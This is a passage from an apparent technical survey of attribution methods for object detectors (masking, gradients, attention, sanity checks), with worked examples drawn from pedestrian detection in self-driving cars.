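The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but the difference between the columns matters if a detector misses a pedestrian whose legs and head are both in shadow. Headlights that lit only her legs would restore the detection if the cues were redundant, but would have no effect if they were complementary. Hiding one cue at a time is also misleading. If the cues are redundant, hiding either one lowers the similarity by only 0.05, so neither seems important.

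The last row shows the interaction, which is what the two cues contribute together minus what each contributes alone. For the redundant cues this is 0.55 − 0.50 − 0.50, or −0.45. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) uses this idea in a method called VX-CODE, which scores groups of patches jointly. VX-CODE starts from a blank image and repeatedly adds the patch, or the group of two or three patches, that raises the similarity most given what is already visible. Once the legs are visible, a redundant head adds little, so the next patch may be a piece of the background that adds more. VX-CODE can also work in reverse, by removing patches from the full image.

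Testing every group would be slow, since a 16-by-16 grid contains 32,640 pairs of patches. VX-CODE therefore combines only the 30 patches with the largest individual effects, which leaves 435 pairs. It also stops forming groups once it has chosen a tenth of the patches. For pairs, these shortcuts reduced the time per object from 768 seconds to 96.

To check VX-CODE against a known cause, Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. The detector learned to use the marker as well as the object. For one aeroplane, VX-CODE identified both cues, while D-RISE highlighted only the marker. They also applied VX-CODE to ordinary errors and concluded that the sky had led a detector to label a dog as a bird. This is plausible because photographs of birds often include sky, but replacing the sky and checking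 whether the label changes would test it directly.

VX-CODE also scored better than D-RISE on a standard test that adds patches to a blank image in order of importance and measures how quickly the detection returns. With the transformer detector DETR on everyday photographs, VX-CODE scored 0.909 and D-RISE scored 0.839. VX-CODE has a built-in advantage on this test because it chooses patches to raise the same similarity that the test measures. Its lead was smaller for badly placed boxes (0.787 against 0.759) than for wrong labels (0.738 against 0.627). Yamauchi and colleagues did not report results for objects that the detector had missed entirely.

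### Masks that follow the image

D-RISE generates its random grids without regard to what is in the picture, so one cell may cover half a face and part of a wall. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) instead divide the image into segments and hide random selections of them. Their method, D-MFPP, uses segments of several sizes and the same similarity score as D-RISE. It must segment every new image, which takes time.

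*D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines random masks with segment masks. It makes the random masks once and reuses them for every image. Making a full set of 5,000 took about 78 seconds. The method worked best with 25% random masks and 75% segment masks. Andres and Del Ser tested it with YOLOv8 on everyday photographs and counted how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the object's box.

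| Method | 5,000 masks | 500 masks |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| D-CRISP (25% random) | 97.4% | 91.5% |
| D-MFPP | 98.4% | 96.8% |

D-CRISP with 500 masks did slightly better than D-RISE with 5,000, using a tenth as many detector runs. D-MFPP did better still, so whether to include random masks depends on how long segmentation takes. This test also favours maps that stay within the bounding box, even though a detector may use evidence outside it, such as a tap when finding a sink.

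The results may not hold for driving. Andres and Del Ser report good results for small objects, but their "small" group includes boxes of up to 66,636 square pixels, or about 258 by 258. The pedestrian in our examples covers 4,000 square pixels. They also explained only detections with a confidence above 0.7, so they did not test the weak candidates that account for many misses. Segments can also cause errors. When the detector found a person reflected in a mirror, the segment-based maps tended to highlight the whole mirror, while D-RISE focused on the head. At night, the maps could similarly highlight a dark road along with a dark coat if the segmentation merged them.

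### Updating maps across video frames

Even with 500 masks, these methods are too slow to explain every frame of a video. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) introduces INCX, a tool that avoids most of this computation by making a full D-RISE map only for the first frame. INCX then follows each object with the tracker SORT, which matches boxes by position. When an object's box moves or grows, INCX moves and stretches the old map by the same amount.

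INCX also extracts a "sufficient explanation", a set of pixels that still produces the detection when everything else is black. It keeps the pixels whose map values exceed a cut-off and runs the detector to check whether they are enough. It then adjusts the cut-off, halving the search range each time, to find a small sufficient region. In later frames, the search starts near the previous frame's cut-off, so it needs fewer detector runs.

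Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested INCX with three detectors on four driving datasets. They describe it as two orders of magnitude faster than D-RISE, but their measurements support this in only one of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset. That was Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, where the time fell from 170.55 seconds to 1.06, a factor of 161. The median speedup was a factor of about 14, and the smallest was about 6, with the transformer RT-DETR on nuScenes. On KITTI, which has ten frames per second, INCX took between 2.15 and 4.23 seconds. If these are times per frame, as they appear to be, INCX is not yet fast enough for live video.

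On the test that adds pixels to a blank image, INCX scored within about 5% of D-RISE. The correlation between the two methods' maps ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The sufficient explanations agreed less well, with an average IoU between 0.33 and 0.71 depending on the dataset and detector. The D-RISE maps used for comparison were also coarse, made with 1,000 masks on a grid of 4 by 4 cells. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, each cell is 320 pixels across, too large to separate a distant pedestrian's legs from her coat. Two maps can therefore agree closely at that scale and still differ in the details that would explain why a detector missed an object.

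INCX assumes that an object is rigid, doesn't rotate and has similar maps in consecutive frames. Calderón-Peña and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that objects tend not to disappear or materialize, but a detector's boxes can flicker even when the objects don't. Without a box, INCX has nothing to match the old map to, so it can't explain a frame in which the detector missed the object. After a set time, it stops searching for a match.

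INCX also has a problem when labels change, because it updates the map from the position of the box and ignores the label. Suppose the label on the invented speed sign switches between "60" and "80" because two nearly equal scores change places. The real map for each label may hardly change, and the copied map is then a fair approximation of the map for "60". But the copied map looks the same before and after the switch, so it can't explain why the label changed. If the label switches because glare has covered the first digit, the real map does change and the copied one is out of date.

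Calderón-Peña and colleagues did not test INCX on flickering labels. A test could compute full D-RISE maps for both labels in the frames just before and after a label switch and compare them with INCX's copies. Running D-RISE twice on the same frame with different random masks would show how much of the difference is noise.

### Removing lidar points

With lidar, hiding part of the input means removing points. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to 3D detectors. It divides the space around the car into small cubes and, in each run, keeps or removes all the points in a cube together. It turns and shifts the cubes at random between runs, so that neighbouring points aren't always kept or removed together. A point's importance is the average similarity over the runs in which it was present, as in the example with the legs and kerb.

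Lidar is harder to sample than a photograph because distant objects fill fewer cubes. In the KITTI data, a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away. If the same share of points were removed from both, the detector might always miss the distant car and always find the near one, which would not show which points mattered for either car. The method therefore removes a larger share of the nearby cubes.

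After the Tempe crash, a similar analysis might have shown whether Uber's classifier depended on the points from the bicycle or those from the woman. But OccAM's Laser sets the similarity to zero whenever the label differs from the target's. If removing a few points changed "vehicle" to "other", the object would count as lost, even if the box hadn't moved. Recording which label each subset of points produced would be more informative for an object with an unstable label.

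### Are masked images a fair test?

Detectors are trained on ordinary street images, but D-RISE tests them on images with about half the scene blacked out. A detector's score may fall because a pedestrian's legs are hidden or because the image looks strange. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that this can be a serious problem for image classifiers. When small parts of an image were hidden, convolutional networks gave the wrong label regardless of which parts were missing, and seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask. In one example, also discussed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network labelled a randomly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. Explanations from LIME, which also hides parts of the image, could be indistinguishable from random ones.

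D-RISE has some protection against this because all its masks are about equally strange. If strangeness lowered every similarity by the same amount, the ranking of the regions would not change. To test D-RISE on a planted cue, Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images with a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box, then moved the dot. The detector reported a hydrant where there was none, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This shows that masking can find a strong, isolated cue, but the faint outline of a pedestrian at night may be harder to distinguish from the effects of the mask.

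Black masks are also a problem in dark scenes because covering a black coat with black barely changes the image. The coat will then seem unimportant even if its darkness is the reason the detector missed the pedestrian. Blurring has a similar problem because a blurred dark coat is still dark. Yamauchi and colleagues found that VX-CODE gave nearly identical test results with black and blurred patches, but they used everyday photographs. Neither kind of patch would show how the detector would respond to a lighter coat.

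Several researchers have tried to make the altered images more natural, for example by inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) reports that inpainted images were statistically closer to the originals than images with masked pixels. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies the idea to ecological images. If a pedestrian's legs are hidden, however, the most plausible replacement is another pair of legs. The detector would then still find the pedestrian, and the legs would seem not to matter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns more generally that the choice of inpainting model, or of blur, can create new problems.

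Another approach keeps the masks but gives less weight to the least natural images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) multiplies each result by an estimate of how likely the altered image is to belong with the original data. If the masks black out half of every image, however, few images may look natural enough to rely on.

Hiding parts of the input works better for lidar than for camera images. Schinagl and colleagues argue that real scans often lack groups of neighbouring points because one object partly hides another. Removing points doesn't reproduce this exactly, since it leaves an empty gap where a real obstacle would reflect the laser and add points of its own. But a detector trained on street scans will have seen many incomplete cars and pedestrians.

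In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) apply the mask within the network's layers instead of painting it on the image. They report that this removes or minimizes the influence of the mask's shape and colour, and that adding masked images to the training data is not enough to achieve this. Their technique requires access to the network's internals, so it lacks the main advantage of a black-box method. Researchers with that access can also trace a score back to the pixels directly, without running the detector thousands of times.

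## Attribution from gradients and attention

A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number in a network, it gives the rate at which a chosen output would rise or fall if that number increased slightly while the others stayed the same. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises a pedestrian's score by 0.002, the slope for that activation is 0.2. Training already requires these slopes, so standard software can calculate them all in one backward pass, whereas D-RISE runs the detector thousands of times. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this speed as useful for quick inspection and debugging, but warns that a map can look good without reflecting the model.

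The simplest gradient map plots the slope for every pixel. These maps are detailed but noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for different classes look nearly identical. Later methods therefore take the slopes at a layer inside the network.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights every car

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose cells still correspond to places in the image but whose numbers tend to represent parts of objects. The k-th number from every cell forms a grid called a channel, Aᵏ. One channel might respond to wheels, for example. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight αₖ and adds up the weighted channels to make the map L:

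αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Here y is the score for a class, i and j give a cell's position, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is the channel's average slope over the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that support the class remain.

Averaging the slopes makes sense for a classifier, which has one score for the whole picture, but it can highlight the wrong object when a detector finds several of the same class. Suppose that a grid has 100 cells and the wheel channel has an activation of 4 at a car on the left and 5 at a car on the right. The slope of the left car's score with respect to this channel is 0.9 at the left car and zero everywhere else, so the average is 0.009. To explain the left car's score, Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and gets 0.036 for the left car and 0.045 for the right one. The right car is brighter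 on the map, even though a small change to its activation would not affect the left car's score.

### ODAM: a separate map for each box

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solve this problem by keeping the slope at each position. ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps) starts from a single number Y that belongs to one box, such as its class score or the position of its left edge:

wₖ = Φ(∂Y/∂Aᵏ)

H = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ ∘ Aᵏ )

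Φ is a slight blur that reduces noise, and its width depends on the object's size. The symbol ∘ means that each cell's weight multiplies the activation in the same cell. In the example, the left car gets 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 before blurring and the right car gets 0 × 5 = 0.

ODAM separates neighbouring objects because a detector usually calculates a box's score mainly from features near that box, so the gradients are small elsewhere. The separation isn't perfect. In one of Zhao and Chan's examples, a person was fixing a wheel near two parked motorcycles, and the detector reported a third motorcycle on top of the person. The map for this false detection highlighted parts of the two real motorcycles, which suggests that the false evidence came from them.

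Since Y can be any output, ODAM can also explain the edges of a box. Zhao and Chan found that the maps for class scores concentrated on the middle of an object, while those for edges concentrated on its extremities. When a detector misplaced the right edge of a surfboard's box, the map for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one case and the horizon in another. A similar map could help explain why a pedestrian's box has the right label but overlaps her too little to count as a correct detection. The standard map shows features that push an edge outward, and reversing the sign of the slopes shows those that pull it inward.

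Zhao and Chan compared the methods on everyday photographs, using FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. They included only objects that the detector had located with an IoU above 0.9.

| | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.79 | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.78 | 43.35 | 50.33 |
| Brightest point inside the object's box | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
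| Share of highlighting on other objects | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |

The insertion test from the previous section adds pixels to a blank image, and the deletion test removes the most important pixels first. The last row counts only highlighting inside objects' boxes. ODAM's biggest advantage is in separating objects, but it is almost level with D-RISE on deletion.

ODAM produced a map in about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE took about three minutes with 5,000 masks, although one set of D-RISE runs can explain every object in the image. The 2 milliseconds apparently exclude running the detector. In another test, on an older graphics card, ODAM took 0.21 seconds per object, including the detector's run time.

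ODAM does not always lead on insertion. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports insertion scores on everyday photographs of 0.0745 for ODAM, 0.0760 for Grad-CAM and 0.1538 for RISE, the masking method that D-RISE extends. Anyone choosing a method for a detector should probably repeat the test on that detector.

### Using the maps to improve a detector

When two pedestrians walk side by side, their boxes can overlap so much that non-maximum suppression treats them as duplicates and deletes one. Zhao and Chan use Odam-NMS to reduce these misses by also comparing the boxes' ODAM maps. It keeps both boxes if they overlap heavily but their maps have a correlation of at most 0.2, which suggests two different people. If the correlation is above 0.8, it deletes the lower-scoring box, even when the overlap is small.

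This works best if the maps are distinct, so Zhao and Chan also changed how they trained the detector. Their method, Odam-Train, compares the maps for candidate boxes. If two maps have a cosine similarity of c, it adds a penalty of −log c when the boxes belong to the same object and −log(1 − c) when they belong to different ones.

They tested Odam-Train and Odam-NMS together on CrowdHuman, a dataset with about 23 people per image. Among people whose boxes overlapped another person's with an IoU above 0.5, the share that FCOS found rose from 61.6% to 75.1%. Odam-Train with ordinary non-maximum suppression reached 65.3%, so most of the gain came from Odam-NMS, the new way of removing duplicates. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 64.2% to 68.2%. FCOS became slower, taking 0.178 seconds per image instead of 0.114. Odam-NMS also depended on Odam-Train. Without that training, Odam-NMS with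 the same settings raised FCOS's log-average miss rate, a measure that is sensitive to false positives, from 45.5 to 54.0.

These results are good evidence that the maps contain information about which person a box belongs to, but weaker evidence that the maps show what the score depends on. Odam-Train lowered ODAM's insertion score on everyday photographs from 50.33 to 46.66. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, because a map confined to one object leaves out any context the detector uses. Odam-Train also produces a different network, so it can't help investigators explain a miss by a detector already in use.

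### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

The gradient can be zero even for a feature the detector depends on. Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian rises with her contrast against the road, from 0 at no contrast to 1 at a contrast of 0.5, and then stays at 1. If her contrast is 1, a slight change in it doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. But the detector would miss her if she had no contrast at all.

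Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline image x′, often entirely black, to the real image x. If F is the score, the value for pixel i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, which correctly credits the contrast with the whole score. With many pixels, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the scores for the real image and the baseline. Programs approximate the integral by calculating the slopes at a series of steps, so 50 steps require 50 backward passes.

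The choice of baseline matters in dark scenes. The formula multiplies the average slope by the difference between a pixel and its baseline value, so a black baseline gives a black coat a value of zero, however much the detector's score depends on it. Hiding a dark coat with a black mask has the same problem. A grey baseline would give the coat a value, but would also change the values of everything else.

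*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to lidar detectors and sums the results over many scenes to make one map per class. For cars 5 to 8 metres away, the maps tend to highlight the left corner for the detector PointPillars and an L-shaped area for another detector, SECOND. A lidar usually detects two sides of a car, which form an L from above. Two detectors may therefore depend on different parts of the same car, and an explanation for one may not apply to the other. A map summed over many cars also can't show why a detector missed a particular one.

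Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides a score among the neurons that produced it, working backward one layer at a time. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, the basic rule gives it this share of j's relevance R:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ] × Rⱼ

The sum over h covers all the neurons that feed into j. If the layers have no bias terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer:

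Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = the score

For example, suppose a score of 6 is the sum of 8 from a neuron that responds to legs and −2 from one that responds to glare. These contributions are the neurons' relevance. If the leg neuron has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, LRP divides its relevance of 8 between them in proportion, so they receive 6 and 2. The total is still 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. Later versions of LRP also trace relevance through internal features that correspond to concepts such as "wheel".

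The negative values could be useful for explaining misses. A score of 1 may come from 8 for the legs and −7 for the glare, which means the network found strong evidence but the glare mostly cancelled it, or from 1 for the legs alone, which means it found little evidence. When the contributions nearly cancel, however, the rule divides by a number close to zero and the shares become unstable. Practical versions add a small term to prevent this, so the totals no longer match exactly. LRP also needs its own implementation for each architecture, and Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, note that it has proved difficult to apply to transformers.

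### Attention maps in transformer detectors

Transformer detectors seem to offer an easier way to make a map. Each object query gathers information from the image through a mechanism called cross-attention, which calculates a weight for every position:

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

Q contains the vectors for the object queries, K contains a vector describing each image position, and d is the length of these vectors. Softmax makes each object query's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to average the vectors in V, which hold the information to pass on. Arranging an object query's weights over the image gives an attention map without a backward pass or masks.

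But a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. The weight doesn't reflect the content of V at that position or whether later layers use it. Because the weights are always positive, they don't show whether a position counted as evidence for or against a pedestrian. They must also add up to 1, so even an object query that finds nothing spreads a total weight of 1 over the image. In many transformers, an encoder has already mixed information between positions before cross-attention, so the vector at a pedestrian's legs may also carry information about her bicycle.

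Zhao and Chan saw some of these problems when they compared the attention maps of DETR, the original transformer detector, with ODAM. In one image, the encoder's attention for a remote control covered more of its surroundings than the ODAM map for its class score. In another, the decoder's attention highlighted every extremity of a zebra, but only ODAM showed which of them mattered for the right edge of the box.

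Gradient-weighted attention tries to repair this by multiplying each weight by the slope of the score with respect to that weight. Suppose that an object query gives the kerb a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's legs 0.3. If the slope is 0 for the kerb and 2 for the legs, the products are 0 and 0.6, and the kerb disappears from the map. The slope takes account of V and of everything the later layers do with it. The usual method then averages the products over the parallel sets of attention weights ("heads") in each layer and removes negative values:

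S = mean over layers of ( mean over heads of ∇A ∘ A )⁺

This fixes the problem of unused information, but it still describes small changes only and can't undo mixing that happened earlier in the network.

### Six cameras at once

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested both kinds of map on SpatialDETR, a 3D detector in which every object query can gather information from six cameras around the car. They compared gradient-weighted attention with raw attention taken from the last layer, averaged over all six layers, or reduced to its maximum over all layers and heads. They also tried Gradient Rollout, a more complex method that tracks how object queries exchange information with one another.

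The layers emphasized different parts of an object. For pedestrians, the weights were mostly on the lower torso and legs, but each layer favoured a different part of the body. Petsiuk and colleagues instead found, using masking, that the upper body mattered most, though they used other detectors and everyday photographs. Because the layers differ, a map from the last layer alone leaves out much of what the object query gathered.

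To test the maps, Beemelmanns and colleagues masked the images starting with the most highlighted parts and measured how quickly the overall detection score on nuScenes fell. They then repeated the test starting with the least highlighted parts. All five methods did better than random maps. Gradient-weighted attention and the maximum of raw attention did best, followed by the mean, while the last layer and Gradient Rollout did worse. The maximum of raw attention matched gradient-weighted attention while using much less memory and time.

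SpatialDETR has no encoder to mix the image positions beforehand, which may have helped raw attention. The test also combined the maps for all detected objects and measured the score for the whole dataset, so a map that outlined every vehicle and pedestrian would probably do well without explaining any single detection.

For objects visible to two cameras, Beemelmanns and colleagues also estimated each camera's contribution from its share of the attention. This would be useful in an investigation where glare had affected one camera. But the share shows only where an object query gathered information. To learn whether the detector could have detected the object without one of the cameras, investigators would have to black out that camera and run the detector again.

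### Newer attention methods

*PIEDet* (2026) criticizes masking and gradient methods because they run separately from the detector's decision process, which makes it hard to guarantee that their maps match it. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) makes a similar argument for using attention, which is part of that process. Its method picks the object query whose box best matches the target, follows it through all six decoder layers and combines the attention maps. Regions with a high weight in every layer stand out most.

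EIVE was compared with other methods on five 2D transformer detectors. The table gives the class-score results for Deformable DETR, in which each object query gathers information from a few points rather than the whole image. ExDark contains low-light photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes.

| | ODAM | D-RISE | EIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, everyday photographs | 0.273 | 0.270 | 0.387 |
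| Insertion, ExDark | 0.227 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| Insertion, Cityscapes | 0.139 | 0.171 | 0.235 |
| Deletion, everyday photographs | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
| Deletion, ExDark | 0.322 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| Deletion, Cityscapes | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.156 |

EIVE did best on insertion but slightly worse than D-RISE on deletion. Its compact maps seem to cover regions that are enough to restore a detection, but the detector can often use other evidence when those regions are missing. D-RISE also beat ODAM on both tests in the dark and on the street scenes. EIVE was faster, adding 0.08 to 0.37 seconds per object with this detector, compared with 0.20 to 0.54 for ODAM and 16 to 43 for D-RISE with 2,000 masks.

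All these figures are for correct detections. Xiang and colleagues show errors in which DETR drew the box accurately but gave it the wrong label. When it labelled a person as a bed, the attention had spread to pillows and a quilt. When it labelled a cup as a bowl, the attention was on the container's overall shape rather than the handle. They conclude that the surroundings caused the errors. This may be right, but the attention could also have spread because the network had already begun to classify the person as a bed. Removing the pillows and running DETR again would help show which explanation is right.

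Xiang and colleagues also trained detectors to keep their attention near the object. On ExDark, at the larger of two image sizes, this raised DAB-DETR's mAP from 37.0% to 38.1% but lowered its mAP for small objects from 8.7% to 5.2%. That drop would be a serious drawback for detecting distant pedestrians at night. Deformable DETR improved on both measures at the same image size.

### Starting from a discarded box

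The attention maps of Beemelmanns and colleagues leave out object queries that score below the detection threshold, so a missed pedestrian gets no map. This is a design choice, since both gradient and attention maps can also start from a discarded candidate box.

The difficulty is choosing the box. Suppose a missed pedestrian has three candidates, and the confidence threshold is 0.3.

| Candidate box | IoU with her true box | Pedestrian score | Product |
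|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

*DExT* uses the closest box, which would be A. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019), which examines objects that a detector misses for a single frame, takes the highest-scoring anchor among those with an IoU above 0.5, which would be B. EIVE multiplies the class score by the IoU and would also pick B. B is usually the best choice, because it needed only a slightly higher score to count as a detection. C already has a high enough score but its edges are wrong, so the maps for its edges are more relevant. In an example from *DExT*, a detector reported only one of several chairs. The maps for the edges of that box also covered the neighbouring chairs, which suggests that the detector had merged them into a single object. It could merge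 a group of pedestrians in the same way.

If the proposal step removed every box near the pedestrian, the gradient has to start from an objectness score. If non-maximum suppression removed the pedestrian's box, that box may have had a high score, and the attribution map will look like that of a successful detection.

With a suitable box, ODAM can show which regions support the pedestrian's low score. A second map of the negative values, which ReLU normally removes, may show something that lowers the score, such as a headlight behind her.

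Neither map shows what evidence is missing. Suppose the pedestrian scores 0.28 because her dark coat blends into the road, so a channel that normally responds to torsos has zero activation there. ODAM multiplies the gradient by this activation, so the channel adds nothing to the map at the coat, however large the gradient is. Her faintly lit legs are the brightest part of the map because they keep the score from falling below 0.28. A viewer could easily conclude that the legs caused the miss.

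Plotting the slopes without the activations avoids this, but the slopes describe only the effects of slight changes. If a torso channel doesn't respond until the coat is considerably lighter, its slope is zero as well. A change that would raise the score may also be unrelated to why it was low. For example, the slopes might indicate that slightly brighter shoes would raise the score from 0.28 to 0.31, enough for a detection. But if her shoes were just as dark in the previous frame, when she scored 0.34, their darkness doesn't explain the drop.

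## Do attribution maps describe the detector?

People tend to trust a map that highlights the object and distrust one that highlights the road. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two easily confused qualities. A map is plausible if it fits the way people think, and faithful if it highlights what the detector's output depends on. Suppose a detector recognizes pedestrians mainly by the stripes of a crosswalk. A faithful map would highlight the stripes, which would look odd. A map that highlighted the pedestrian would be more plausible but unfaithful, and an engineer who trusted it would not suspect that the detector might miss people who cross elsewhere.

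Researchers can check a map against a known answer by planting a cue, such as the blue dot beside the fire hydrants. This works only for a detector trained on that cue, so they need indirect tests for ordinary detectors.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test. They made an attribution map for a trained image classifier, replaced the network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. The scrambled network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the map can't be showing what the original network learned. They scrambled the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also one at a time.

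They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A large network can memorize such labels (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images), even though the labels are unrelated to the pictures. If a map is the same for this network as for the one trained on the correct labels, it doesn't explain how the original network connected a picture with its label.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method calculates gradients but discards negative values as it works backward through the network's ReLUs, which produces crisp maps that people find appealing. The maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

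Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the slopes are meaningless. In a map of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. Someone who plotted only the size of each value, as many programs do, could mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation.

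*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that these results depend on the choice of task. The pictures in the original tests mostly showed a single object, often centred or on a blank background. Even a random network responds to contrast, so its map may highlight the same object as the correct map for the trained network. The two maps can then look alike even though the method has described both networks accurately. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers test.

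To remove this problem, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where they knew the correct maps would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should debug a network with a map that doesn't depend on that network. But they worry that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the revised version.

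Despite their reply, guided backpropagation isn't safe for every task. On the original tasks, its map looked the same whether or not the network had learned anything, and a user with a single map can't tell whether the same would happen on their own task. Street scenes are more like the paired photographs, because they contain many objects and the map should pick out one. The confounding is therefore probably weaker for detectors, although it would return with a lone pedestrian on an empty road.

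### The randomization test on detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues scrambled the weights of Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, the older SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. They made maps for the class scores and for the edges of the bounding boxes.

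For 15 images, they compared the maps from before and after scrambling the detector and scored them on six visual criteria. A method lost a point if the scrambled detector's map acted as an edge detector, still highlighted only the object of interest, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained a point for each of these it avoided. It also gained or lost a point on each of three other criteria: whether the scrambled detector's map spread over several objects, whether its texture changed, and whether its range of values changed. A method that earned any point received one extra, so the maximum was 7. SmoothGrad made no difference to the scores.

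| | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The table supports this, but part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Without them, guided backpropagation has nothing to discard and becomes the plain gradient, which passed the original tests. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after scrambling. This pattern raised the numerical similarity between the maps from before and after scrambling, although its centre had moved.

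Some of the evidence is also weak. The scores come from visual judgements of 15 images, and the paper contradicts itself about the weight test. It states that every method passes because the maps changed, but also that Faster R-CNN fails. It concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, yet Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on a version of SSD that they had trained to find marine debris in sonar images. All four methods passed that test.

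If the result does depend on the detector, a pass on one detector is weak evidence about another. An investigator would have to scramble the weights of the detector involved in the crash, which is easy with access to the network. A pass would rule out only the worst failure, because a map may change whenever the weights change and still misrepresent what they do.

### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

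Most comparisons of attribution methods use scores that researchers can calculate for many images. The pointing game checks whether a map's brightest point falls inside the object's true box or outline. An energy-based version measures the share of the highlighting that falls inside the box.

Deletion and insertion instead run the detector as they remove or restore pixels, starting with the most highlighted, and plot its score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly during insertion, giving a large one.

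Suppose the crosswalk detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.80. The crosswalk stripes contribute 0.50, her legs 0.20 and her coat 0.10, and a nearby wall contributes nothing. Only her legs and coat are inside her bounding box. Map A outlines the pedestrian, while map B ranks the four patches by how much they contribute to the score.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | coat, legs, stripes, wall | stripes, legs, coat, wall |
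| Score during deletion | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0, 0 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score during insertion | 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |

The area is the average height of the curve. For map A's deletion curve, the average heights over the four steps are 0.75, 0.60, 0.25 and 0, so the area is 0.40.

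Map B fails the pointing game because it correctly ranks the stripes as the most important evidence, while map A passes despite ranking them third. A program could pass nearly every round without examining the network by placing a dot in the middle of each correct output box. The pointing game measures faithfulness only if the detector relies on the object itself, and users often make a map to find out whether it does.

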